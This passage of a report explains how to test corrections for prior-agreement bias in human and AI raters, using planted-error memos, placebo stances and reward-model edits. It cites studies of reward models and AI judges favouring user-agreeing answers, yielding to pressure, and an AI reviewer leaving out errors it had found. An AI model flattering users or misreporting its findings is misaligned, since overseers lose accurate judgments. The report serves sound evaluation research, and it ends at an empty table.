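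Experimenters recruit officials who support and oppose a minimum wage increase, record each official's view, and randomly assign each one of the four memos (for or against an increase, with errors or clean). They should also test the memos on people with no view on the wage, who ought to find each error about equally often in the memos for and against an increase. If these readers find the factory more suspicious when it opened in the towns that raised the wage, the two versions do not match.

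Evaluators need the survey extract because they cannot detect a misread source without seeing it. In the study of AI judges and patient records, adding the records to a list of the agent's actions raised discrimination by 0.39 overall and by 0.64 for misreported clinical values. The causal error is likely to be hard for AI evaluators. In *C2-Faith* (2026), the altered argument steps that o4-mini wrongly accepted tended to sound plausible but contain nothing concrete to check. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best of several AI reviewing systems reported only 27% of the errors inserted into 115 papers, and numerical inconsistencies and mistakes about causal direction were among the main reasons for failure.

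Experimenters also have to distinguish the errors evaluators notice from the ones they report. The *ProReviewer* system's final review omitted some of the errors it had identified in its working notes. One human reviewer recalled, in a letter to Times Higher Education, listing three fatal flaws in a *BMJ* test paper and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted more. If officials stop after finding a few serious errors mainly when they disagree with a memo, they will report fewer of the errors in those memos, and the test will understate the bias.

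Instructions can greatly affect reporting. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) had AI models judge court cases in which a lawyer's argument contained a planted error. The models repeated the error in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings but explicitly corrected it in only 9%. When their instructions stated a duty to address such errors, they corrected it in 25%. Experimenters should therefore ask officials to list every problem they can find, then show them the three passages and ask whether each is sound. Whoever matches the officials' comments to the planted errors should not know the officials' views.

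If officials find fewer errors in memos they agree with, this may still be partly reasonable, since a busy official has some reason to check surprising claims first. But an adviser trained on their ratings would lose less reward for a mistake when the person asking liked the conclusion.

### Real errors and suspicious evaluators

Planted errors may be easier to find than the errors that matter most in AI advice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which discusses AI-written research, argues that training on human feedback makes work look correct to human judges, so the remaining errors will resemble those that people miss. Park and colleagues found some evidence of this in AI-generated explanations that contained no planted errors. Missing steps made up roughly 56–68% of the problems, and their participants had found missing steps the hardest errors to detect.

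Planting only arithmetic slips would therefore overstate how many errors evaluators catch. It might also misrepresent the effect of agreement, because anyone who redoes a calculation will see that it is wrong, whereas readers who already believe a conclusion may fill in a missing step themselves. Experimenters can make the test more realistic by taking mistakes that specialists have found in real AI-written memos and copying them into both versions. The test will still leave out the kinds of error that specialists overlook.

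Evaluators may also start looking for errors once they suspect a test. If they then check both versions with equal care, the difference between congenial and uncongenial memos will shrink, and a correction may seem to have worked when evaluators were only being careful because they suspected a test. The available evidence suggests this happens slowly, if at all. *BMJ* reviewers found only slightly more errors in their third paper than in their first, even though every paper contained many. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who saw three errors at the start made slightly more unnecessary corrections afterwards, but the difference may have been due to chance.

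Warnings may not remove the bias either. Recchia and colleagues still found substantial confirmation bias under conditions designed to counteract it. Before the antibiotics experiment, the researchers told reviewers that a test manuscript might arrive during the year, but did not tell them which manuscript it was. Developers could do the same by mixing a few test memos, most with only one error, into the ordinary memos their evaluators rate.

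## What does a placebo stance test?

A correction for prior-agreement bias can itself distort ratings. To check for this, experimenters can apply the correction to a placebo stance, which is a stance that cannot be relevant to the quality of the advice. If the procedure is sound, they should find no agreement effect. If they do find one, it comes from the procedure or from something else about the evaluators.

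### The logic of a placebo test

Economists often use placebo tests when they cannot run an experiment. In the usual form, described by Athey and Imbens (2016) in *The State of Applied Econometrics*, a researcher repeats the main analysis on an outcome that the treatment cannot have affected and checks whether the estimate is close to zero. In one of their examples, winning a large prize in the Massachusetts lottery appeared to reduce later earnings by $5,740, after adjustment for differences between people who won one and people who did not. But only half the people surveyed had responded, and some people buy more tickets than others, so the two groups might have differed from the start. Athey and Imbens therefore applied the same adjustment to earnings in the year before the win, which the prize could not have changed. The estimate was −$530 with a standard error of $780, which is consistent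 with zero.

A widely used dataset on job training failed the same test. Even after adjustment, trainees' earnings before the programme differed from the comparison group's by nearly three standard errors. The adjustment had not made the groups comparable, which casts doubt on any estimate of the programme's effect that relies on that adjustment.

Researchers can also replace the supposed cause rather than the outcome. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) discusses Peisakhin and Rozenas's study of Ukrainian voting. Places with better reception of Russian television news voted more for pro-Russian parties, but they might have favoured Russia anyway. Peisakhin and Rozenas therefore repeated the analysis with reception of Russian sports channels, which should not change votes, and found no such relationship.

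The placebo must have no effect of its own, yet resemble the real cause closely enough to reveal the suspected flaw. The test also needs enough data to catch a real flaw reliably. If it gives a false alarm 5% of the time and would catch a real flaw 90% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the method is sound by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. If it would catch the flaw only 30% of the time, a pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. *The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies* (Ye, Chen and Zhang, 2022) notes that a failure does not necessarily overturn the original conclusion.

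Experimenters could apply this logic to ratings in three ways. All three are proposals for testing a correction, though researchers have used similar methods for other purposes.

| Placebo stance | Where researchers have used a similar method | What a non-zero effect suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's view on an unrelated issue | Political science, as with the sports channels | Confounding: something else about the evaluators affects both their views and their ratings |
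| Recorded priors shuffled among evaluators | Studies of household energy use | An artefact of the adjustment |
| A stance assigned at random or falsely attributed to the evaluator | Debating competitions and experiments on choice blindness | A wish to appear consistent or fair, or a newly adopted belief |

### A view on an unrelated issue

Suppose experimenters ask officials about the minimum wage and also about whether the country should keep changing its clocks twice a year. Supporters of a higher wage happen to favour the clock change more often. The experimenters therefore count officials who favour it as "agreeing" with memos for a wage increase, and officials who oppose it as "agreeing" with memos against one. They then estimate

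corrected rating = a + b × agreement on the wage + c × agreement on the clocks + error.

Agreement on the wage has to stay in the equation. Eggers and colleagues explain that, for placebo treatments in general, the real and placebo causes may be correlated. If they are, leaving out the real cause would let the placebo pick up part of its effect.

If c is not zero, something like party loyalty may influence both the officials' opinions and their ratings, and b probably contains some of the same confounding. A less worrying possibility is that an official's view on the clocks carries extra information about how strongly they hold their view on the wage, because a yes-or-no question about the wage records opinions crudely.

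The clock question may also be an imperfect placebo. Rohde and Hazlett (2024), in *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes*, show how to use one anyway. If the two kinds of agreement vary by the same amount, their formula becomes

true agreement effect = b − k × (c − d),

where d is any effect that the view on the clocks really has on ratings, and k is the confounding in b divided by the confounding in c. The data cannot supply k or d, so researchers have to try a range of plausible values. Say b is 0.5 points, c is 0.3 and d is zero. The true residual agreement effect is 0.35 if k is 0.5, 0.2 if k is 1, and −0.1 if k is 2. In the last case the correction has removed too much, although b alone suggested that it had removed too little.

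In Rohde and Hazlett's simulated example, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of k. Exercise actually reduced the risk of heart disease by 10 percentage points, but an analysis that ignored socioeconomic status showed a 17-point increase. Using vitamin supplements as the placebo and assuming equal confounding after rescaling (k = 1) gave a 2-point reduction. Recovering the true figure required a k of 1.45.

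### Shuffled priors

In the second version, experimenters keep each evaluator's ratings but replace the evaluator's recorded prior with someone else's. *Who cuts emissions, who turns up the heat?* used this method to check its estimates of the effect of energy-efficiency measures, reassigning the measures among households 1,600 times. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges for promoting daily water and energy* (2025) reassigned its human participants to groups 10,000 times and found average effects of −0.0001 and −0.0032, while the effects for the original groups were clearly larger.

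Experimenters have to rerun the whole correction on the shuffled data, including the step that estimates the bias. Suppose a developer estimates a two-point bias from the real priors, then subtracts two points from every rating that the shuffled records label congenial. This will create a two-point gap in the other direction, but only because the deduction was estimated from the real priors.

Some corrections fail even when experimenters rerun them properly. Suppose equal numbers of supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage rate equally sound memos, and everyone gives 8 to memos they agree with and 6 to the others. The correction calculates how much higher each evaluator rates the memos they agree with, and subtracts that gap from their ratings of those memos. If the gap is negative, the correction changes nothing, because its developers assume that a negative gap cannot be prior-agreement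 bias. With the real priors, every gap is two points, so every 8 falls to 6, the residual agreement effect is zero, and the correction seems to have worked.

After a shuffle, about half the evaluators still have the right label and half have the wrong one.

| | Evaluators with the right label | Evaluators with the wrong label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled congenial, before correction | 8 | 6 | 7 |
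| Labelled uncongenial, before correction | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Labelled congenial, after correction | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Labelled uncongenial, after correction | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The shuffled labels did not predict scores before the correction, but afterwards memos labelled congenial scored a point lower, because the correction removed the positive gaps and kept the negative ones. This did no harm with the real priors only because every real gap was positive. If evaluators had no bias and their gaps varied by chance around zero, with a standard deviation of one point, the same rule would overcorrect, lowering scores for congenial advice by an average of 0.4 points. A rule that also removed negative gaps would pass the shuffled test.

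One shuffle could mislead by chance, so experimenters should repeat it many times. Coglianese and Fang (2026), in *An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies*, ran more than 134,000 analyses of invented events, such as one in Nebraska in October 1998. If the estimates from such analyses centre on zero, the method is unbiased. Their spread shows how large an effect chance alone can produce.

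Repeated placebo tests can also show that a method reports significant effects too often. Eggers and colleagues describe how Fowler and Hall checked the claim that shark attacks reduced Woodrow Wilson's vote in New Jersey in 1916. Fowler and Hall repeated the original analysis for 593 combinations of state and election year without shark attacks. The analysis found a significant effect in 27% of them, rather than the expected 5%. It had treated counties as independent, but political events may affect coastal counties together. An analysis of ratings could go wrong in the same way if it treated 20 ratings from one official as independent.

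However, shuffling cannot detect confounding, because it breaks the link between an evaluator's prior and everything else about them, including how much they know. A correction that treats the effect of knowledge as bias could therefore pass the test.

### A choice the evaluator never made

Experimenters could also mislead evaluators about the evaluators' own views. They might tell officials that an earlier questionnaire recorded them as opposing a higher minimum wage, when it did not, and see whether their ratings change. Officials who believe this might give a memo supporting an increase a lower rating to appear consistent, or a higher one to appear fair. The two motives could cancel out across a group, so an average change of zero would not show that neither was present.

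This test works only if evaluators accept the false record. Research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that their choice has been swapped, suggests that many would. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers in each of 20 pairs. For four pairs per person, the next page showed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to explain their choice. They did not report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials.

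Wu sorted the explanations by the answer they described. Some defended the answer the participant had rejected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. Other explanations still described the original choice, which suggests that the participants remembered it at some level. Others were too vague to match to either answer.

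The 91% figure probably overstates how many swaps went unnoticed, because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said the answer was not the one they had chosen. Nine people never said this but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The answers were also short and unfamiliar, and participants could no longer compare them. In an earlier experiment on moral and political attitudes, which Wu cites, people detected between a third and a half of the changes. An official with firm views on the minimum wage might be more likely to notice a swap.

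The swaps came after participants had chosen, so the result shows how readily people will defend a choice they did not make, not that 91% of preference labels are wrong. In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some labels before training reward models. Reversing 10% of them at random reduced a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy check would barely reveal the change.

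Wu also tested 15 AI judges, all older models, by calmly telling each one that it had preferred the other answer. Nine accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. The judges could still see their earlier responses, so many of them could reject the statement just by checking. When their earlier response contained a choice but no reasons, four models accepted the statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

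Pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated a judge's choice but said the other answer was much better and the judge should reconsider, the median model gave way 91.4% of the time. Experimenters who attribute a stance to an AI judge should therefore state it neutrally. Otherwise they may measure deference to the speaker instead of a tendency to stay consistent.

### When the stance becomes real

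A falsely attributed stance stops being a placebo once the evaluator adopts it. Wu cites experiments in which people's later choices of faces followed preferences they had never expressed, and reversing people's answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote. If officials come to believe that they oppose a higher wage and then mark down memos that support it, the effect is real prior-agreement bias, based on a prior that the experimenters created.

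People can adopt a stance even when they know it was assigned by chance. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, which assign debaters to a side at random. The 473 debaters answered factual questions whose answers would help one side or the other. Before they knew their sides, the two groups' beliefs were the same. After 15 minutes of preparation, each side gave a higher probability to facts that helped its own case, and the gap between the sides was 7.2 percentage points. The sides also came to differ by 5.9 points in how likely they thought teams arguing for the motion were to win in other rooms. Schwardmann and colleagues found no clear effect of the assigned side on how debaters divided money between charities before the debate.

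The debaters could win money for accurate answers, so they had a reason to report their actual beliefs rather than try to appear consistent. Raising the prize tenfold did not eliminate the effect, and neither did an hour of hearing both sides. But the debaters had spent 15 minutes preparing arguments, so only telling an official which side they are on might have a smaller effect.

A placebo stance test could mislead if the assigned stance changes beliefs even slightly. Suppose supporters and opponents of a higher wage differ by 40 percentage points in how likely they think it is to work, and this produces a two-point gap in their ratings. If the rating gap is proportional to the difference in belief, an assigned stance that moves beliefs 7 percentage points apart would produce a gap of 0.35 points. Experimenters who assumed that the stance had no effect on beliefs would attribute that whole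 gap to the correction procedure.

Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for evaluators' beliefs again after the ratings, and by revealing the assigned stance only after evaluators have read the memo. In an experiment by Babcock and colleagues, which Schwardmann and colleagues review, pairs of people negotiated over a fictitious lawsuit. Pairs who learned their sides before reading the case disagreed about a fair settlement by about one standard deviation more than pairs who learned them afterwards. A later replication found effects about half as large. If a stance revealed after reading still changes the ratings, uneven attention during the first reading cannot be the cause.

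### Answers without an opinion

All of these tests assume that a recorded prior reflects something the evaluator believes. But survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no settled opinion on. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found the same problem in ratings of AI answers. One person gave the same exchange, in which a model replied to "Hello" with a greeting, ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

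Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the same person's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that 57% reflected no real preference. In another 32%, people seemed to have formed a preference on the spot, depending on which consideration came to mind. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could seem either balanced or evasive. These percentages cover only inconsistent ratings, so they do not show how common the problem is among all ratings.

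Evaluators without an opinion can make a faulty correction look successful. Suppose 30% of officials have no view on the minimum wage and answer the stance question at random, while the rest rate memos they agree with two points too high. The average gap between memos labelled congenial and uncongenial is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points, so subtracting 1.4 points from every rating labelled congenial brings it to zero. But officials with real opinions still favour congenial memos by 0.6 points, and the other officials' corrected ratings are now 1.4 points too low for memos that match their random answers.

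Experimenters can find some of these officials by offering a "no opinion" option and by asking the question again a few weeks later. Someone who answers a yes-or-no question at random will give the same answer twice half the time, so repeating the question only once would miss about half of the officials who answer this way.

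## How can correction methods be compared fairly?

Published results for different corrections are hard to compare because researchers rarely test two methods on the same items or measure bias in the same way. For example, Rahman and colleagues tested debate on COVID-19 claims with human judges, while many tests of reward-model corrections use mathematics problems and general-knowledge quizzes. A developer choosing between these methods needs to test them on the same items, using the same measure of bias.

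### One audit set, several groups

The comparison starts with an audit set, which is a fixed collection of items. Developers test every correction on this set before training any model with that correction. The labour ministry's audit set might include questions about wages with known answers, memos with planted errors, and pairs of memos that differ only in their conclusion.

Some corrections change what evaluators see or do, such as hiding the conclusion or staging a debate. Each of these needs its own group of evaluators. Developers should randomly assign supporters and opponents of a higher wage to the groups; the COVID-19 experiment did not use random assignment. Groups should also have equal time, since evaluators who spent an extra half hour on a single memo might improve as much as those who spent it on a debate.

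Other corrections, such as averaging the ratings of opposing camps or deducting points for agreement, only process finished ratings. Developers can apply them all to the ratings of one uncorrected group, provided they estimate any deduction on some items and test it on others. They need the uncorrected group anyway, because the size of the bias depends on the items. A remaining gap of 5 points is a good result if the gap was 20 points before the correction, but a poor one if it was 6.

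Another useful control is a sham correction. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that gave less weight to comparisons a judge model had flagged as biased. They also trained versions that reduced the weight of every comparison equally, and one that assigned weights at random. These controls did no better than the uncorrected model, so the benefit came from reducing the weight of the right comparisons, not from lower weights in general.

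For each group, developers should record the gap between congenial and uncongenial advice, separately for correct and wrong items, along with overall accuracy and the number of planted errors found. Two methods can remove the same amount of bias but affect accuracy very differently. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used training data that wrongly favoured answers in bold type or lists. The uncorrected reward model preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%, where 50% would be neutral. Deleting the biased examples reduced these figures to 49.0% and 52.5%. The researchers' own method, which penalises the model if its internal state reveals which answer has the biased feature, reduced them to 51.2% and 52.0%. But deleting examples lowered accuracy on all four parts of a standard benchmark, by 4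 to 8 points, whereas the penalty lowered it by 5 points on one part and raised it by 6 to 9 on the others.

Choosing the method with the smallest measured gap also makes that method look better than it is. Suppose five methods each leave a gap of 6 points, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 3 points. The lowest of the five estimates will on average be about 2.5 points, which is 3.5 points too low. Developers should therefore test the chosen method again on new items.

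### Adjusting for priors that are imperfectly measured

Whenever recorded priors contain errors, deducting points for agreement with them leaves some of the bias, and the obvious check cannot detect it. Officials who answer at random introduce such errors, and careless answers from people with real opinions have a similar effect.

Let a be how strongly an evaluator really agrees with a memo's conclusion, and let each unit of agreement add τ points to the rating. For simplicity, suppose the memos are equally sound, so that the whole effect is unwarranted:

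R = quality + τ × a + chance.

Developers cannot observe a. They have a questionnaire answer, m = a + u, where u is random error, such as a hasty choice on a seven-point scale. The reliability of the questionnaire is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in agreement. If it is 0.7, a regression of ratings on answers gives

estimated effect = cov(R, m) / var(m) = τ × var(a) / var(m) = 0.7τ.

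The error in the answers has diluted the estimate. Developers now deduct 0.7τ × m from every rating. Since m rises by one unit, on average, for every unit of a, the corrected ratings have

remaining effect of real agreement = τ − 0.7τ = 0.3τ

remaining effect of recorded agreement = 0.7τ − 0.7τ = 0.

If the true effect is 2 points, the correction removes 1.4 and leaves 0.6, but a check against the questionnaire shows exactly zero remaining bias. Testing on new memos doesn't help if the developers reuse the questionnaire answers, because each evaluator's answer still contains the same error.

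A second measure of priors reveals the problem, provided its errors are independent of the first measure's errors. Developers could ask officials a few weeks later how likely a higher wage is to raise the incomes of the poorest households, or look up their public statements. If this measure also has a reliability of 0.7, the estimated remaining effect will be 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 points, and dividing by 0.7 gives the true figure of 0.6. If the two measures share half their error, perhaps because some officials conceal an unpopular view both times, the estimate before dividing will be only 0.21.

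Two measures also allow a better correction. The ratio cov(R, m₂) / cov(m, m₂), where m₂ is the second measure, gives the full effect of 2 points because the independent errors drop out. Deducting 2 × m then removes the effect of real agreement completely, although it makes individual ratings noisier. But a check against the first questionnaire would show an effect of −0.6 and wrongly suggest overcorrection. Developers who relied on that check would reject this correction in favor of the one that leaves 30% of the bias.

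A similar problem occurs in reward models. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that combines grades on a list of criteria, including a penalty for sycophancy. The researchers had models evaluate the same text after the user said they liked or disliked it. Stronger penalties shrank the gap between the two evaluations but did not close it. The researchers attribute this partly to imprecise grading. If the grader gives the more sycophantic answer the lower sycophancy score, a penalty of any size will favour that answer.

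### Pools with unequal biases

Averaging opposing camps also leaves some bias when one camp is more biased than the other. Suppose supporters of a higher minimum wage rate memos in favour of it 12 points out of 100 above equally sound memos against it, and opponents rate them 8 points below. With equal numbers in the pool, the average is

½ × (+12) + ½ × (−8) = +2 points,

so the reward model learns a small preference for higher wages. A pool of 40% supporters and 60% opponents would cancel exactly, but developers can find that mix only by measuring both biases, and it may be wrong for the next subject.

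Adding evaluators in the same proportions makes the remaining 2-point effect easier to detect but does not reduce it. If individual evaluators' gaps vary with a standard deviation of 30 points, developers need about 1,800 people for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With a pool of 100, they would usually miss it and the pool would appear unbiased.

Combining evaluators cannot cancel a bias they all share. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, propose finding the features that every rater's judgments have in common and training the reward model only on those. They point out that if every rater relies on a misleading feature, the method cannot distinguish it from a real sign of quality. When people rate answers to their own requests, an answer's agreement with the rater could be such a feature.

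### Editing a reward model

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the bias that remains after a reward model is corrected. The researchers tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the right option highest when nobody had suggested an answer. They then added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

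The 63% figure comes from the oldest model, which is based on a network called DeBERTa, and may overstate that model's tendency to agree. When the user suggested the right answer to questions the model could already answer, it chose that answer only 60% of the time, so any suggestion, right or wrong, seems to have disrupted its scores. The evidence of agreement is much clearer for AllenAI's model, which accepted 58% of wrong suggestions and 99.6% of right ones.

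The correction was a linear edit. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, the vector h, from which it computes the score. Fein and colleagues averaged these vectors over answers that agreed with the user's suggestion and over answers that did not. The difference between the two averages, rescaled to length 1, is a direction p that should represent agreement. The edit removes whatever part of each vector lies along that direction:

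edited h = h − (p · h) p.

To measure the downside, they also counted how often a correct suggestion led the model to the right answer on questions it had originally got wrong. The table gives each benchmark equal weight, so its figures differ slightly from the 24% to 63% above.

| Reward model | Accepted wrong suggestions, before → after | Accepted helpful suggestions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
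| DeBERTa | 67.3% → 64.4% | 43.5% → 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% → 34.8% | 47.3% → 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% → 18.3% | 43.6% → 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% → 50.1% | 81.8% → 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% → 24.5% | 39.2% → 26.5% |

On average, the edit reduced agreement with wrong suggestions by about 6 points and agreement with helpful ones by 24. It significantly reduced agreement with wrong suggestions in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and in all 12 it also reduced agreement with helpful ones. On school mathematics, the edit made AllenAI's model accept more wrong suggestions (up from 75.6% to 88.7%) and fewer helpful ones (down from 96.3% to 27.6%).

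Whether such an edit is worthwhile depends on how often users are right. If the model answers correctly whenever it resists a wrong suggestion, the average figures imply that the edit is worthwhile only when wrong suggestions on questions the model can answer are more than four times as common as right suggestions on questions it cannot.

Fein and colleagues' explanation is that the models represent agreement with facts and agreement with errors in much the same way. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish the two from the models' internal vectors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for distinguishing long answers from short ones. An edit that removes a single direction therefore cannot remove agreement with errors while keeping agreement with facts.

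The same kind of edit worked better for simpler biases, such as preferences for length, for confident wording or for an option's position in a list. To see whether these edits did general harm, Fein and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether any loss of quality is smaller than a set margin. They set the margin at 5 percentage points of accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models. Average accuracy was 70.1% before the edits and 69.3% with all of them applied, a drop well within the margin.

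However, the five-point allowance was generous. The researchers chose it because it matches the spread among the top-ranked models, so a model could fall several places in the ranking after an edit and still pass. A general benchmark may also contain few questions on which the user supplies a useful answer, so a correction that destroyed helpful agreement could pass. Developers therefore need a separate margin for that loss.

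### Corrections that go too far

Fein and colleagues' results for length show that overcorrection can remain in models that developers regard as fixed. Developers trained the newer models on data selected to remove a preference for long answers. For each school mathematics problem, the researchers prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length and a padded version of the correct answer. AllenAI's model preferred the ordinary correct answer to the wrong one 81.2% of the time, but the padded one only 56.2% of the time. It had learned to penalise length even when that meant choosing a wrong answer. DeBERTa, which had no such training, had the opposite bias, preferring the ordinary correct answer 49.5% of the time and the padded one 83.7%. After the edit, AllenAI's model preferred the padded answer to the wrong one 75.5% of the time and DeBERTa did so 46.6% of the time, each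 much closer to that model's result for ordinary answers.

A plain correlation would have missed AllenAI's problem. On RewardBench2, its scores rose with length (a correlation of 0.37), which looks like a remaining preference for long answers, but longer answers on that benchmark may often have been better. A raw gap between congenial and uncongenial advice presents the same difficulty, and the solution in both cases is to hold correctness fixed.

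Averages over many requests can hide overcorrection too. Fein and colleagues compared their edit with a method by Huang and colleagues that adjusts scores for length across all requests. On the pooled data, Huang's method reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But a developer who uses best-of-N selection compares answers to a single request. Within requests, the correlation's average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and for one model the correlation reversed from +0.09 to −0.23. For prior-agreement bias, developers should likewise compare congenial and uncongenial answers to the same request.

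A correction can also go too far because of the examples it uses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) retrained reward models on artificial pairs in which the worse answer had an added fault, such as jargon, vagueness or excessive agreement with the user. They measured how often the models' choices conflicted with the majority vote of three people. The average rate of conflict across five faults fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the rate for sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had already chosen sycophantic answers less often than people did, and retraining pushed them further in that direction. The answer with added agreement was the worse one in every artificial pair, so the models could not learn from those pairs when agreement is justified.

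The rise is about 4 pairs in 100, and how to interpret it depends on the standard used for comparison. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat human preferences as the target. If people favour flattering answers more than they should, a model that disagrees with them may be closer to the truth. Their data do not show whether this is the case, because the test pairs had no known right answer.

Researchers who work on sycophantic advisers have developed more direct tests of overcorrection. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and added a tentative suggestion of the right answer. With the paper's training method, models accepted between 64.8% and 79.6% of these corrections. Asking a Llama 2 model to reason step by step produced a slightly higher rate than the new method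 did (75.2% against 72.1%). It would therefore have ranked first in a comparison based only on accepted corrections, even though it did poorly at resisting wrong suggestions.

The trade-off may be difficult to avoid. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measured how often models gave way to unsupported pressure and how often they changed their answers in response to real evidence. Methods that reduced the first often reduced the second too, even when the researchers trained models both to resist pressure and to respond to evidence. The two behaviours relied on overlapping parts of the network, which is consistent with what Fein and colleagues found in reward models. The overlap varied between models and tasks, and a more selective intervention brought modest gains for some models.

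*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) adds a comparison that can distinguish a model that changes its answers selectively from one that resists changing them at all. The researchers attribute the same answer either to the user or to a source described as reliable. On half the questions, the endorsed answer is right and the model's first answer was wrong. A good correction should reduce the influence of the user's opinion but not that of the reliable source. Developers could include the same items in an audit set for AI evaluators.

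### Tests with injected bias

Many tests of reward-model corrections use a bias that the researchers inserted. They therefore know exactly what the correction should remove, but the inserted bias is often much simpler than the real one.

In their sycophancy experiment, Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to some of the answers in a training set. In the hardest version, 80% of the training pairs contained the phrase, which appeared in the preferred answer 70% of the time. They then tested reward models on ordinary pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the worse answer. The uncorrected model's accuracy was 86.4% on ordinary pairs and 79.7% on altered ones. The corrected model's accuracy was 87.2% and 86.2%, so the drop in accuracy shrank from 6.7 points to 1.0.

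This test cannot detect overcorrection, because a model that penalised the phrase would do well on it. For example, in another of Li and colleagues' conditions, a fifth of the training pairs contained the phrase, usually with the worse answer, and even the uncorrected model scored 91.0% on altered pairs and 85.5% on ordinary ones. Adding the phrase to the better answer as well would have revealed the penalty. The correction was less successful with length bias, which occurred naturally. It reduced the correlation between length and reward only from 0.533 to 0.468, although some of that correlation may reflect real differences in quality.

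Horter and colleagues simulated the raters as well. They used questions designed to provoke errors such as anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first figure they see, and labelled the biased answer as better three times out of four. Before any training, the model chose the right answer 42.4% of the time. Training on these labels without correction lowered this to 1.8%, while training that gave less weight to flagged comparisons raised it to 67.6%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points.

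The remaining errors were concentrated in the types of bias that the judge model was bad at identifying. For 21 types, the judge identified the more biased answer over 85% of the time, and accuracy improved by more than 80 points. For four other types, the judge was right less than 55% of the time, and accuracy improved by 1 point or less. An average over all types would hide those four failures.

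Prior-agreement bias could easily be another failure of this kind. A judge model can detect an anchoring error from the question and the chosen answer, but a single comparison doesn't show whether an official preferred a memo for its evidence or for its conclusion, particularly when the judge has no information about what the official believed. Before relying on this method, developers would have to give the judge the official's recorded prior, which may contain errors, and test the judge's accuracy on items with known answers.

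### Can a model predict whether a correction works on people?

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, found that testing corrections on simulated people can give the wrong answer. Developers may be tempted to start there because testing every correction on human evaluators is expensive. Feroz and Kunst asked OpenAI's o3-mini to replace emotive words in ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, without changing the argument. In one headline, "attack" became "criticism". They then randomly showed 176 Republican participants either the original or the softened version of each headline.

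The change had no detectable effect on these readers. On a seven-point scale, it changed perceived bias against conservatives by −0.09 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.04. Trust, perceived completeness and openness to the argument did not change detectably either. But when Feroz and Kunst gave o3-mini each participant's profile and asked it to respond as that person, perceived bias in the simulated responses fell by 0.44 points. Five other models, including GPT-5, also predicted a clear reduction, the smallest being 0.24 points.

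A weak test could have made the correction look successful with people too. When a separate group of 100 conservatives saw both versions of each headline side by side, they rated the softened ones as less biased, at 59.4 out of 100 compared with 63.1. But the softening did not affect how people judged a headline on its own. Evaluators of AI advice should therefore see each memo as they normally would when rating it.

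In a second experiment, o3-mini reframed the headlines in a style that conservatives might prefer. This increased conservatives' trust and their willingness to engage with the headlines, without causing a negative reaction from liberals. The simulated readers usually changed in the same direction as the human participants, but the models overestimated some of the effects, and three wrongly predicted that liberals would react negatively. All six models also predicted that reframing would work better on people who identified strongly with their political group, but this was not true of the human participants.

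Even the human result is not clear evidence of less bias, because the reframed headlines often made weaker claims. For example, a statement that a policy was a licence to discriminate became a report that some people viewed it that way. Readers may have trusted the new version more because it was easier to defend. To tell whether reduced bias or weaker claims explained the result, researchers would need headlines of known accuracy and a version that made weaker claims without adopting a conservative style.

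Simulated evaluators can still help developers find confusing items or mistakes in a procedure. But if people will supply the ratings, developers should use results from people to choose between corrections.

### What each method tends to leave

The table lists the residual effect to look for with each kind of correction. The entry for debate is based on the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment.

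| Correction | Typical residue | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
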